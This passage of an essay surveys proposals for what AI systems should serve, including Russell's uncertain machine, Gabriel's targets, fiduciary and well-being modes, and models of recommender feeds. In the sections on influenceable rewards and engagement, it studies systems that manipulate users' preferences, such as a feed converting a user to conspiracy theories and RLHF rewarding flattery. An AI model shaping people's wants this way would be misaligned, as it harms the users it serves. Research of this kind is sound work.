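An unspoken judgment can also affect the help a person gets. In the Carlson interview, Altman said he worried most about small decisions, such as a reply's tone and how much information it contains. If a model has learned to treat some requests as pointless, it may answer them more briefly or carelessly, and the user couldn't know why. Telling the retired man that the project looks like a waste of time would be rude, but he could at least disagree. These objections are much weaker when someone asks for a judgment, as the founder did about her plan.

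## Proposals for what AI systems should serve

Even a developer who would rather leave people's wants unexamined has to train a system towards some goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that the goal should be human preferences and nothing else. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, restates three principles from his book *Human Compatible* (2019):

- The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
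- At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

### Russell's uncertain machine

The uncertainty is there to prevent disasters like that of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then couldn't eat. A machine that treated his request as evidence about what he wanted, rather than as a fixed objective, would have a reason to check whether he meant to include his food before acting.

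The same reasoning applies to the viewer at 1 a.m. Suppose a machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to her preferring another hour, which would be worth 1 to her, and 0.4 to her preferring sleep, in which case the hour would be worth −2. Playing on has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and stopping the feed is worth 0. If the annoyance of being asked takes away 0.05 and she answers accurately, asking is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the machine should ask. The weak point is the assumption that she answers accurately, because her answer at 1 a.m. is open to the same doubts as the rest of her behaviour at that hour.

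Russell wants machines to respond to human values and needs "whatever they are" because people can't necessarily put their values into words, so designers can't simply write them in. That reason doesn't settle whether a machine should count every preference it discovers, though "whatever they are" sounds as if it should. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that Russell himself lists anti-social preferences among the problems for aligning AI with what people prefer.

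In *Human Compatible* he takes over Harsanyi's exclusion, so that the machine gives no weight to the satisfaction one person gets from another's suffering. To see what this involves, suppose the employee's utility depends on his own well-being, $w_E$, and on his colleague's, $w_C$:

$$U_E = w_E + c\,w_C$$

If he is fond of the colleague, $c$ is positive. If he is malicious, $c$ is negative, and the exclusion amounts to replacing it with zero. Now suppose he is envious instead, so that what bothers him is the gap between them. With $e$ for the strength of his envy,

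$$U_E = w_E - e\,(w_C - w_E) = (1+e)\,w_E - e\,w_C$$

Envy of a colleague, like malice, puts a negative weight on the colleague's well-being. A designer who removes every such weight removes envy and malice, but also many preferences that most people find harmless, such as a runner's wish to finish ahead of her rivals.

Behaviour alone won't always reveal the motive. Suppose the employee will get a £1,000 bonus either way, and would rather his colleague got £1,000 than £3,000. He may be malicious or envious, or he may think the colleague doesn't deserve £3,000 after taking credit for someone else's work. Many people would ignore malice and envy but listen to a complaint about fairness. A machine could look for more evidence, such as whether he minds when somebody who earned a large bonus gets one, but it can't apply the exclusion until it has some idea why he has the preference.

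So Russell's machine isn't fully content-neutral. It has to examine a preference at least enough to tell whether it is for someone else's harm, and the rule that such preferences don't count comes from the designer rather than from anybody's behaviour. On other matters the machine stays neutral, and lamp posts count for as much as mathematics if the retired man wants them as much. With one victim and one avenger, the colleague's preferences will usually outweigh the revenge even without the exclusion. The exclusion makes the most difference when many people enjoy one person's suffering.

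### Gabriel's six targets

Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that learning from people's choices is not enough to make a machine ethical, because people may choose badly. Someone still has to decide whose behaviour it learns from, and whether to exclude people who are plainly unethical. Gabriel considers six things an AI system might serve. Each later option fixes a fault in the earlier ones but has its own difficulty.

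The simplest target is the user's instructions, but a system may follow them too literally. Gabriel's example is a system that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score, and went round in circles, scoring highly without ever finishing the race. A system that served the user's intentions would work out what the user meant, which takes much knowledge of language and customs. But understanding a user's plan perfectly doesn't make the plan any better. Gabriel adds that a very fast system would often have to act before anyone had formed an intention about the case.

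Revealed preferences help with those cases, because the system can work from what people have done before. But behaviour is ambiguous, as with watch time on YouTube, and it is a poor guide to situations that people rarely face, such as emergencies. People also prefer things that harm them, want to control or hurt others, or want too little because they are used to having too little. Gabriel sees no clear reason why such preferences should have any authority over what a machine does.

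Serving informed preferences resolves the founder's case, but it requires the designer to correct the preferences the system observes and to have some idea of which corrections are right. It doesn't resolve the employee's case because, as David Hume thought, a person can know all the facts, reason well and still have any aim. Some philosophers reply that reason also rules out worthless aims, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass. Gabriel sets this idea aside because even its supporters don't agree on which aims reason requires.

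The fifth target, the user's interests, is the first that requires the system to evaluate what a want is for. Her interests are what is objectively best for her. Gabriel includes goods such as health, security, education, relationships and self-worth, and he thinks people disagree about these much less than about which aims are rational. He seems right about the core of the list, since hardly anyone needs a theory of well-being to see that a chatbot shouldn't help someone starve herself. But asking whether counting grass is irrational seems much the same as asking whether it is bad for the man who does it. The retired man eats well, has a home and gets plenty of exercise, so a list of basic interests doesn't settle whether his lamp-post project is bad for him.

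A system that serves one person's interests may harm other people. Gabriel points out that stealing may be in a person's interest even though they aren't entitled to steal. If the employee's revenge would get him promoted, a system that served only his interests might help him take it. A system that serves several people needs principles for weighing their claims against each other and for deciding whether animals and future people count.

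Gabriel's last target is values, meaning the system does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". Designers could then adopt a rule like Mill's, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm others. But the definition doesn't settle whether the individual or society defines the values, and the choice can change what the system should do. If the employee defines them and believes in an eye for an eye, the system should help him, but if society defines them, whether it should help the retired man may depend on what society thinks of his hobby. Gabriel thinks designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse as fair, rather than try to identify the true moral theory.

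He also doubts that designers can build a system that accepts any values and choose the values later, because the training method may already favour some of them. Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as it can over time, which suits moral theories that maximise something, such as utilitarianism. It's less obvious how to train a system this way to respect rights, since a right is supposed to hold even when violating it would raise the total.

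### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. Part of their argument concerns expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Under this theory, a rational person can rank any two options, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Two further conditions govern how she treats probabilities. Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

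Suppose the employee's utilities are 10 for revenge, 6 for a public apology and 0 for nothing. A scheme with a 50% chance of revenge and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected utility of 5, so he should accept a certain apology instead. If the chance of revenge rises to 70%, the expected utility rises to 7 and he should go ahead. Expected utility theory helps him decide whether to gamble, but not whether he should value revenge at 10. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that it offers no account of which preferences are acceptable. People form preferences from reasons and values, so a system that records only the preferences lacks the information needed to assess them.

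They argue that RLHF mostly doesn't align a chatbot with anyone's preferences. Developers ask raters how well a response follows the instructions, or whether it is harmful. A dog show judge can give first prize to a poodle without wanting to own one. Raters likewise judge which response is the better one of its kind, and the model learns a standard from many such judgments. This seems right about careful raters who follow written guidelines, but less convincing about a user who presses thumbs-up because the chatbot flattered her, since she may only be reporting what she liked.

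If training already teaches standards, developers could choose those standards openly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the standards of a system's social role, which for a chatbot means the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't pretend to be certain what someone wants. If an islander asks whether to stay at home or leave and become a surgeon, the assistant helps her understand the options without claiming to know which life is better. It may put her settled values ahead of an immediate request. A good assistant also considers other people's interests. It might try to talk a man out of wishing harm in anger, and might refuse a request to harm someone directly.

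Under this ideal, an AI system would treat the employee and the founder much as a sensible person would. The ideal is less useful for the viewer's case, because a feed has no obvious human counterpart. A librarian, a television scheduler and a barman would each respond differently to a customer who should be asleep. Some roles also have bad standards. A casino host who keeps gamblers at the table may be very good at his job. A developer therefore has to defend the role as well as show that the system fits it.

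### Who sets the standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards. In their hypothetical example, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted stories. That doesn't settle whether it should produce them, and giving the copyright holders a veto might be fairer. To judge whether responses are harmful, developers might choose raters from the groups that the harm would affect most. When a system affects hardly anyone except its user, people don't need to agree on its standards, because each person can have a system that suits them. This exception covers the lamp posts and perhaps late-night viewing, but not revenge, which affects other people.

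If people can't reach an agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would accept standards that people would hypothetically agree to. This makes the proposal more practical but less democratic, because someone has to work out what the absent parties would have said.

Laukkonen and colleagues describe attempts at real public consultation. The Collective Intelligence Project, working with Anthropic, recruited a representative group of a thousand people to draft principles for a chatbot. A model trained on those principles was less biased and did equally well on benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its written rules where respondents disagreed with its policy, but it rejected some of their proposals, including one on erotica. Both times, the public had some influence but the company made the final decision. Chinese law, by contrast, requires generative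 AI and recommender systems to conform to core socialist values.

Developers could also ask people for their reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses a language model to combine several justifications for preferences into one principle, and the prompt instructs the model to leave out contextual details. Reasons carry more information than choices alone, but the omitted details may be what mattered. One person might object to helping a furious man write to his boss because he will regret it. Another might object to helping him write to his ex-wife because she has asked him to stop. A general principle about angry messages could leave out both reasons.

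### An opt-in mode for long-term well-being

Some proposals from 2026 go beyond good assistance and aim at the user's well-being. Anderson and colleagues want chatbot providers to offer at least one mode trained for long-term well-being, which users would have to switch on. The ordinary chatbot, trained on immediate approval, would remain available for coding, summaries and similar work.

Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, even though no single answer was bad. The training method that takes the fewest resources is to score each reply for features that psychologists link with well-being, such as helping a person tolerate uncertainty. With more resources, developers could train a second model to predict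 how a conversation will turn out from its first part. The method that takes the most resources is to follow up with users later and compare entire conversations by whether they led to less regret or more clarity.

If the founder switches the mode on and chooses the coach, one of its three roles, the coach can point out that each sale loses money and relate this objection to her stated aim of building a business. It can start gently and then press harder. If she chooses the concierge instead, it might only polish her plan.

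Most of the measures that Anderson and colleagues suggest, such as regret, progress towards goals and questionnaires on life satisfaction, depend partly on the person's own later view. That makes the mode closer to procedural assessment than to substantive assessment. It also makes the mode vulnerable to Parfit's point that being glad of a choice proves little. A chatbot trained to reduce regret could do it by helping people choose better, or by talking them into being content with whatever they chose. (Whether systems do change people's preferences is a separate question.)

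Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by saying that people should have a choice, be able to reverse it, and be told the reasons behind what they are offered. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. This is a good answer, but it limits how much the mode can do, because a founder who only wants praise can stay with the concierge, and someone who never opens the settings keeps the chatbot trained for approval.

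### The chatbot as a fiduciary

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) would impose duties on the provider whether or not the user had switched anything on. Erickson argues that a company takes on responsibilities similar to a fiduciary's when it designs a chatbot to come across as an attentive adviser. A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or investment adviser, has a legal duty to act in a client's best interests. The duty exists because the client lacks the expertise to check the advice, so a dishonest adviser could profit at her expense.

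The central duty is loyalty, which forbids the adviser to profit at the client's expense without her consent. If payday lenders funded a chatbot's provider, the chatbot would have to disclose this to a user who asks about small-business loans. The provider couldn't sell her private conversations in ways that harm her, or prolong chats when doing so harms her mental health. The duty restrains the company's own motives, which are a large part of why users have reason to distrust its judgment, and it requires little view about what the user ought to want.

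The duty to act in a user's best interests does require a view of what is good for her. Erickson thinks a chatbot should decline to give advice on self-harm and refuse to help with illegal or highly unethical acts, but could answer questions about vaping or gambling with a warning about the risks. Developers would draw the line by considering how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it falls on the user or on others. Erickson doesn't offer a rule for weighing these considerations, and accepts that what counts as someone's best interest may vary between cultures.

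### "Positive Alignment"

Laukkonen and colleagues propose "positive alignment", in which AI systems would support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They call most existing work "negative alignment" because it aims to stop systems doing harm, and compare it to a doctor who prevents disease but never promotes health. They also think safety rules already contain value judgments that developers don't acknowledge. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still help someone run a factory farm more efficiently.

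They combine pleasure, satisfied desires, objective goods and virtue in their idea of flourishing, without choosing between theories of well-being. They accept that a good life may include struggle and even suffering. They want users to decide how much guidance to accept, and they want many institutions and communities to adapt AI models to their own values.

These aims don't fit together easily. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that a system with a long memory could put a user's reflective values and long-term projects ahead of her impulsive requests. The viewer might welcome this if it held her to a bedtime she had set. But a system that sorts her wishes into impulsive and reflective ones has already decided a good deal for her. Giving power to communities also doesn't necessarily give it to their members. The retired man might do better with a distant company that had no opinion about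 how he spent his time than with neighbours who thought he should be volunteering.

Laukkonen and colleagues do not answer the hardest questions they raise. They ask when a system may, for the sake of a user's longer-term flourishing, resist what she says she wants, and what should happen if its assessment contradicts hers. They also ask whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing, and who is accountable if a system gets it wrong.

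A developer of such a system has to decide, at least implicitly, whether it needs a user's permission to resist her. If it does, positive alignment comes close to the opt-in mode that Anderson and colleagues propose. If it doesn't, the developer needs a reply to Mill's argument that outsiders who interfere in someone's private life will probably do it wrongly.

### The four wants under two proposals

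Russell's proposal and the fiduciary model are clear rivals, since Russell would have AI systems serve everyone's preferences and the fiduciary model would have them serve one person's best interests. Erickson writes about chatbots, but a similar fiduciary duty could apply to a feed.

| Want | Russell's machine | A fiduciary |
|---|---|---|
| Revenge on the colleague | Counts the colleague's preferences as well as the employee's, but not any pleasure in the colleague's suffering | Acts for the employee, but refuses illegal or highly unethical acts |
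| Another hour at 1 a.m. | Asks, and treats the answer as evidence | Warns her, and discloses that the company profits if she stays |
| Praise for the business plan | Criticises the plan if she would probably rather have a sound business | Criticises the plan because silence would damage her interests |
| The lamp-post list | Helps | Helps |

Small changes to the cases show where the proposals disagree. Suppose the founder already knows about the losses and wants five minutes of encouragement before a meeting. Russell's machine should encourage her, because she prefers it and isn't mistaken about anything. A fiduciary could encourage her too, but if she is about to borrow against her house, it would have to mention the losses again, even if she doesn't want to hear about them.

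Suppose the retired man has a weak heart and plans to do his counting on July afternoons. If he already understands the danger and still prefers to go, Russell's machine would help him plan the route. A fiduciary that treats the walk as Erickson treats vaping would also help him, and would differ only in warning him first.

The proposals differ most in the employee's case. Suppose he has a lawful plan to collect examples of his colleague's mistakes and show them to their manager just before a promotion. Leaving aside any pleasure he takes in it, the plan would benefit his career by 8 units and harm the colleague by 10. Russell's machine should advise against it, because the total is −2. A fiduciary might well help him, much as a lawyer helps a client with a lawful claim that will hurt the other side. The fiduciary standard protects the user, so in this case the colleague is safer with Russell's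 machine.

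## Mathematical models of systems that learn from choices

Russell's machine would learn what people want from what they do, and most feeds already work roughly like this. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that sincerely wants its users to be happy and doesn't care about advertising revenue. The platform still makes them less happy, because it treats longer visits as a sign of happiness.

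They compare the platform to a party host. A guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps, so the host refills it, but the guest is hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

### Two selves and one feed

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the last video appealed to the impulsive self, she goes straight on to the next one. If it didn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and allows for the time she is likely to lose to impulse once she is there. Four quantities describe a visit:

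- $v$ is the average value to her of a video she still gains from.
- $W$ is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- $q$ is the chance, after each video, that she would still gain from the next one.
- $p$ is the chance, after each video, that she continues on impulse.

A visit has two parts. In the first she is still gaining, which lasts for $1/(1-q)$ videos on average, and each video leaves her better off by $v-W$. In the second she has had enough but may keep watching on impulse. This adds $p/(1-p)$ videos on average, and each costs her $W$ because she could have been doing something else. Adding the two parts gives

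$$\text{utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

These formulas apply only while utility is not negative. If a visit would leave her worse off on average, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both numbers are zero.

Suppose a platform starts with $v=2$, $W=1$, $q=0.8$ and $p=0$, and then tries out different kinds of content:

| Content | $v$ | $q$ | $p$ | Length | Utility |
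|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More impulsive appeal | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Stays worthwhile for longer | 2 | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| More impulsive appeal and more value | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Less value, spread over more videos | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| As much impulsive appeal as she will tolerate | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, visits grow from five videos to six. The user ends up worse off than before in one row and better off in the other, but a platform that records only the length of visits measures the same improvement in both.

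If the platform keeps adding impulsive appeal, visits get longer until $p$ reaches 5/6, where they average ten videos and she gains nothing from them. Any further increase makes her stop using the app, so the average falls from ten to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues think this resembles the heavy user who suddenly announces that she is deleting her account. The platform would struggle to explain her departure, because its own measure of her happiness was at its highest just before she left.

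A funny science video may be both harder to stop watching and better than a dull one. Kleinberg and colleagues consider content like this, whose value rises along with its impulsive appeal. In the fourth row, value rises by 0.8 for each unit of $p$. At $p=0.5$ she wastes one video per visit on average, but she enjoys the others so much more that her utility rises from 5 to 6. This is the best the platform can do for her with such content. If it keeps raising $p$ to maximise visit length, it will stop at about 0.90, where she watches 13.6 videos and is back to gaining nothing.

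With these numbers, some impulsive appeal helps her if value rises by more than 0.2 per unit of $p$, and any amount hurts her if it doesn't. A company that tried to eliminate regretted viewing would serve people who like funny science videos less well than it could.

The fifth row involves no impulse. A viewer who wants to mend a tap may watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that maximises visit length differs from the content that is best for the user, the length-maximising content has either more impulsive appeal or lower value spread over a longer visit. They also prove that maximising visit length comes close to maximising utility when no content has much impulsive appeal and all of it has roughly the same value.

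### How a platform could tell the difference

The length of visits doesn't distinguish the second row of the table from the third, but other evidence might, such as the number of people who visit. A busier user, whose time is worth 1.8 per video instead of 1, gains 1 from a visit at the starting point. With the more impulsive content she would lose 0.8, so she stays away, while with the content that stays worthwhile for longer she would gain 1.2. A platform that counted visitors as well as minutes would see some people leave only when the content became more impulsive.

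Companies can learn more about what users want by pausing a feed to ask whether they want to continue. Someone who is still gaining from the feed will probably carry on, while someone who was continuing only on impulse has a chance to leave. If many people leave at the pause, the content is probably hard to stop watching. Companies can also survey users after a visit, though they collect far fewer survey answers than clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to find out where longer visits go with greater satisfaction, and relying on behavioural data only there.

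The model shows how a well-meaning platform can harm its users. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody has derived $p$ or $q$ from first principles and the values in the table are only illustrations. Measuring how far engagement and people's stated preferences differ on a real platform requires an experiment.

The harm in the model is also limited to what users lose by not having a better-designed feed. The reflective self correctly predicts what a visit will be like on average, so nobody keeps using an app that leaves her worse off than staying away. This is probably too optimistic, because someone who underestimates every evening how long she will stay could lose much more.

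### Taking the reflective self's side

Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual preferences and that the impulsive self is an obstacle to them. If the extra video in the second row gave the impulsive self pleasure worth 1.5, and that pleasure counted, the supposed loss of 1 would become a gain of 0.5.

Infante and colleagues would object that there may be no inner rational agent whose preferences are the real ones. The most promising reply seems to be that the viewer often sides with her reflective self, for instance when she sets a limit at nine in the evening. But then her reflective preferences have authority because she endorses them, and the model doesn't apply to someone who stays up late, feels tired the next day and thinks it was worth it.

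The model supports procedural assessment more directly than substantive assessment. The impulsive choice is suspect because of how the user makes it, without considering whether to stay. The value $v$ is whatever the reflective self gets from a video, and the formulas don't depend on what the video is about. If the retired man gets a value of 2 from films about street lighting, then $v=2$. If another man, on reflection, got the same value from watching a woman being humiliated, $v$ would also be 2. Salad in this model is only something the eater is glad to have eaten, although the comparison with junk food may suggest that the content itself matters.

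### A loss without any inner conflict

A feed can also serve people badly when they always choose what they value most. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that offers two items at a time, and the user picks whichever she values more, or neither. Popular items have about the same value for everyone, while niche items have high value for a few people and negative value for the rest.

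Suppose one viewer in twenty values films about street lighting at 19, and the other nineteen value them at −1. The average is zero, so a popular film worth 1 is the safer recommendation. Engagement counts each choice equally, whether the film is worth 1 or 19 to the person who chooses it. Besbes and colleagues prove that if the enthusiasts are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement will never show anyone a niche item, and so will never find out who the enthusiasts are.

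Their alternative is to show each new user one popular item and one niche item, and to stop showing niche items to people whose choices suggest they don't care for them. The platform loses little engagement because users always have a popular item to pick. When popular items are worth 1 and the platform values each future visit at 99% of the one before, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises users' total utility by 53.4%.

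The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the large total gain goes to very few people. In this version of the model, the rarer the enthusiasts are, the more each of them values niche items. In simulations with other distributions of value, Besbes and colleagues also often found a small loss in engagement and a large gain in utility. The remedy requires the platform to give people a chance to show that they like street lighting, but not to decide whether the subject is worth anyone's time.

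### Why behaviour can't separate wants from mistakes

Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume which self to believe. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data about behaviour would remove the need for such assumptions.

They give the example of a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob, who has been betting very confidently, can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of tens. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and both show their cards. She may want the money and expect to win, based on the odds. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a big pot, and expect to lose, based on his confidence. These aims are opposites, but both lead her to call.

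The general result models a person as a reward function combined with a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each thing she might do in each situation, according to how much she wants it. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all her skill, bias and weakness of will. An observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the behaviour regardless of what the person wants.

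Here are four explanations of everything the viewer does, including watching at 1 a.m.:

- She wants some entertainment and some sleep, and is bad at stopping when she is tired.
- She wants exactly what she does at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always gets it wrong.
- She wants nothing, and this is just how she behaves.

All four fit her past behaviour and predict the same future behaviour, so watching her for longer doesn't help tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation. Asking her doesn't help either, because answering is also behaviour. If she says in the morning that she wishes she had stopped, she may be reporting real regret or saying what she thinks a sensible person would say.

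Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation, and find that preferring simpler explanations makes the problem worse. The last three explanations are all close to the simplest possible, because a programmer could write each one by adding very little to a program that reproduces her behaviour. Any sensible explanation also has a reverse, with the opposite wants and the opposite mistakes, that is almost as simple.

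The first explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how large each of her biases is and when it operates. In one experiment, seeing an irrelevant number influenced how much people would pay for things, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would need many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step without proving it, and they label it a conjecture. The whole result also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is very short.

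People constantly guess one another's wants and are often right. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People rely on such assumptions, as well as on her viewing history, when they conclude that the viewer doesn't secretly hate everything she watches.

In practice, a few weak assumptions rule out the absurd explanations, but they help little with the disputed cases. It could be reasonable to assume either that tired people choose badly, which implies that the viewer wants to sleep, or that adults generally do what they want, which implies that she wants to watch.

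The result doesn't settle whether these assumptions should concern the content of people's preferences. An assumption about how people err, such as that they choose badly when tired, is procedural. The assumption that nearly everyone wants to be healthy concerns what wants are for, but it is a claim about what people value, not about what is worth valuing. A designer could make it and still be neutral between an interest in lamp posts and an interest in mathematics. So a system has to make some assumptions about people, but it can still be neutral about the content of their preferences.

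### When the system changes the want

In the models discussed so far, the user's preferences stay the same while a system tries to infer them. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, study this kind of problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their models, a person's reward function depends on her "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

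One of their examples is Bob, who has no interest in conspiracy theories. A system can show him conspiracy content, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing. Bob as he is now rates the first exposure at −100. Once it has changed him, he rates each further exposure at +100. If the system shows him such content at each of $n$ steps, and each step counts as Bob rates it at the time, the total is

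$$-100 + 100(n-1)$$

This is zero after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. A system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, even if it has no stake in conspiracy theories and aims only to please him as much as possible over the whole period.

The trouble is that Bob's ratings disagree, and someone has to choose which of them count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules. Five of them are enough to show the pattern:

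| Whose rating counts | What the system does to Bob |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, if it plans more than two steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Bob's now, with no thought for later steps | Leaves him alone |
| That of every Bob there could be | Leaves him alone |

Carroll and colleagues think some current methods resemble the first two rules. A recommender system trained to maximise total engagement over time counts each click as the user makes it, which is close to the first rule. RLHF is closer to the second, because raters judge a response after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them. These comparisons rely on simplifications, and many feeds optimise engagement only over a short period.

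The other three rules treat Bob well but fail in other cases. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, a system that relies on his starting preferences will keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely, and will draw him back in if he loses interest. A system that ignores later steps will show people clickbait, which gets an immediate click but later loses their trust.

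The last rule, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, allows the system to act only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. This protects all of those possible selves, but it often leaves doing nothing as the only option. A tutor or therapist who followed the rule would have to give up as soon as one possible version of the client objected, even though much of their job is to change people.

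All eight rules either permit influence that seems wrong or forbid too much. Carroll and colleagues call their examples proofs of existence, meaning that each shows a rule can fail but not how often. They assume that the system knows every reward function a person could have and how each action would change her. In practice it would know much less, but they point out that this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. Several of the rules also depend on knowing what Bob would have been like without the system, which is hard to establish for someone who has used a feed since he was twelve.

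#### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues also observe that people's intuitions about such a case can reverse when the same mathematics describes a different story. Suppose Bob is a boy who rates his first piano lesson at −100 but rates each later lesson at +100 once he can play a little. Most people would be glad that his parents persisted. So whatever makes the conspiracy case objectionable is missing from the numbers.

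Someone who believes in substantive assessment will say that the difference between the piano lessons and the conspiracy content is that music is worth loving and conspiracy theories aren't. A procedural explanation also works. The conspiracy content changes Bob by giving him false beliefs, and he would presumably lose interest if he knew the facts, whereas the piano lessons don't deceive anybody.

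A better test would be a feed that made a keen young mathematician equally keen on counting blades of grass, without telling him anything false. If he would have been appalled by this prospect, his earlier preferences give some reason to object, but a boy's dread of piano lessons would give the same reason to object to those. It seems we can object to the feed and not the lessons only if we hold either that music is better than counting grass or that parents may shape a child in ways that a company may not. The second answer is attractive because it explains why we would also be uneasy about a feed that secretly made adults love the piano.

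### Whether satisfying an induced preference is enough

If systems inevitably affect what people want, a designer could try to manage that influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose this as the aim of alignment. They review research suggesting that people often form preferences while choosing and acting, rather than just recalling ones they already have. Even the wording of a question can affect these preferences. For example, people are more favourable to a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. A survey meant to discover what the viewer wants may therefore help to create the preference it records.

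Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how people's preferences develop, so that the changes are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. These mostly procedural standards are sensible, but a company that governs how its users' preferences develop has more power over them than one that only tries to satisfy their existing preferences. Bob's case also shows a difficulty with endorsement, since he would reject the change before his conversion but may endorse it with great conviction afterwards.

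Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create, intensify or narrow, and that satisfying such wants is not the same as flourishing. The paper is conceptual and contains no equations. Ruan's account considers whether people understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims. It also counts health, relationships and meaning as components of a good life.

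Ruan is right that satisfying people's preferences isn't equivalent to making them flourish. If it were, a company could make everyone flourish by training them to want whatever it found cheapest to supply. This resembles the problem of adaptive preferences, except that the supplier of the options also shapes the wants. Satisfying an induced preference may still have value. Heathwood's late-night shopper may go on enjoying her haircutting machine for years. Nearly every taste has some outside cause, and a woman who loves darts because a friend once dragged her to a match has no less reason to enjoy playing.

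The origin of a preference matters more when someone cites the preference as evidence. A company can't defend a feed by pointing to its users' satisfaction if the feed produced the preferences it now satisfies. The company would need evidence it didn't produce, such as what users wanted before they joined or what they choose after a month away.

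## Controlled experiments with feeds and chatbots

The two-selves model explains how a platform can mistake longer visits for happier users, but not how often real platforms do. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song quantified part of the problem in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on their use of social media and other tempting apps. Separately, they paid a randomly chosen group to use those apps less for a few weeks. Setting limits was optional, but people who had the tool cut their use by about 16%. The people who were paid kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that some of their earlier use was habit. Allcott and his co-authors fitted a model of habit and self-control to these results and estimated that self-control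 problems cause 31% of social media use.

For someone who spends 100 minutes a day on these apps, that is 31 minutes she would avoid if she could stick to her own plans. The other 69 minutes would remain, so the estimate doesn't justify treating all scrolling as a lapse. It also assumes that the plan she makes in advance is what she really wants, and Sugden would ask why the plan should outrank the scrolling. The limits are a partial answer, since participants chose to restrict their own later use.

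This estimate is about how long people spend on their phones. A feed can also show people the wrong posts during time they are happy to spend.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and covered the screen while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see similar tweets.

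Someone who follows angry people will see angry posts however the feed ranks them. Because both lists came from the same person's account at the same moment, the researchers could separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom that person had chosen to follow.

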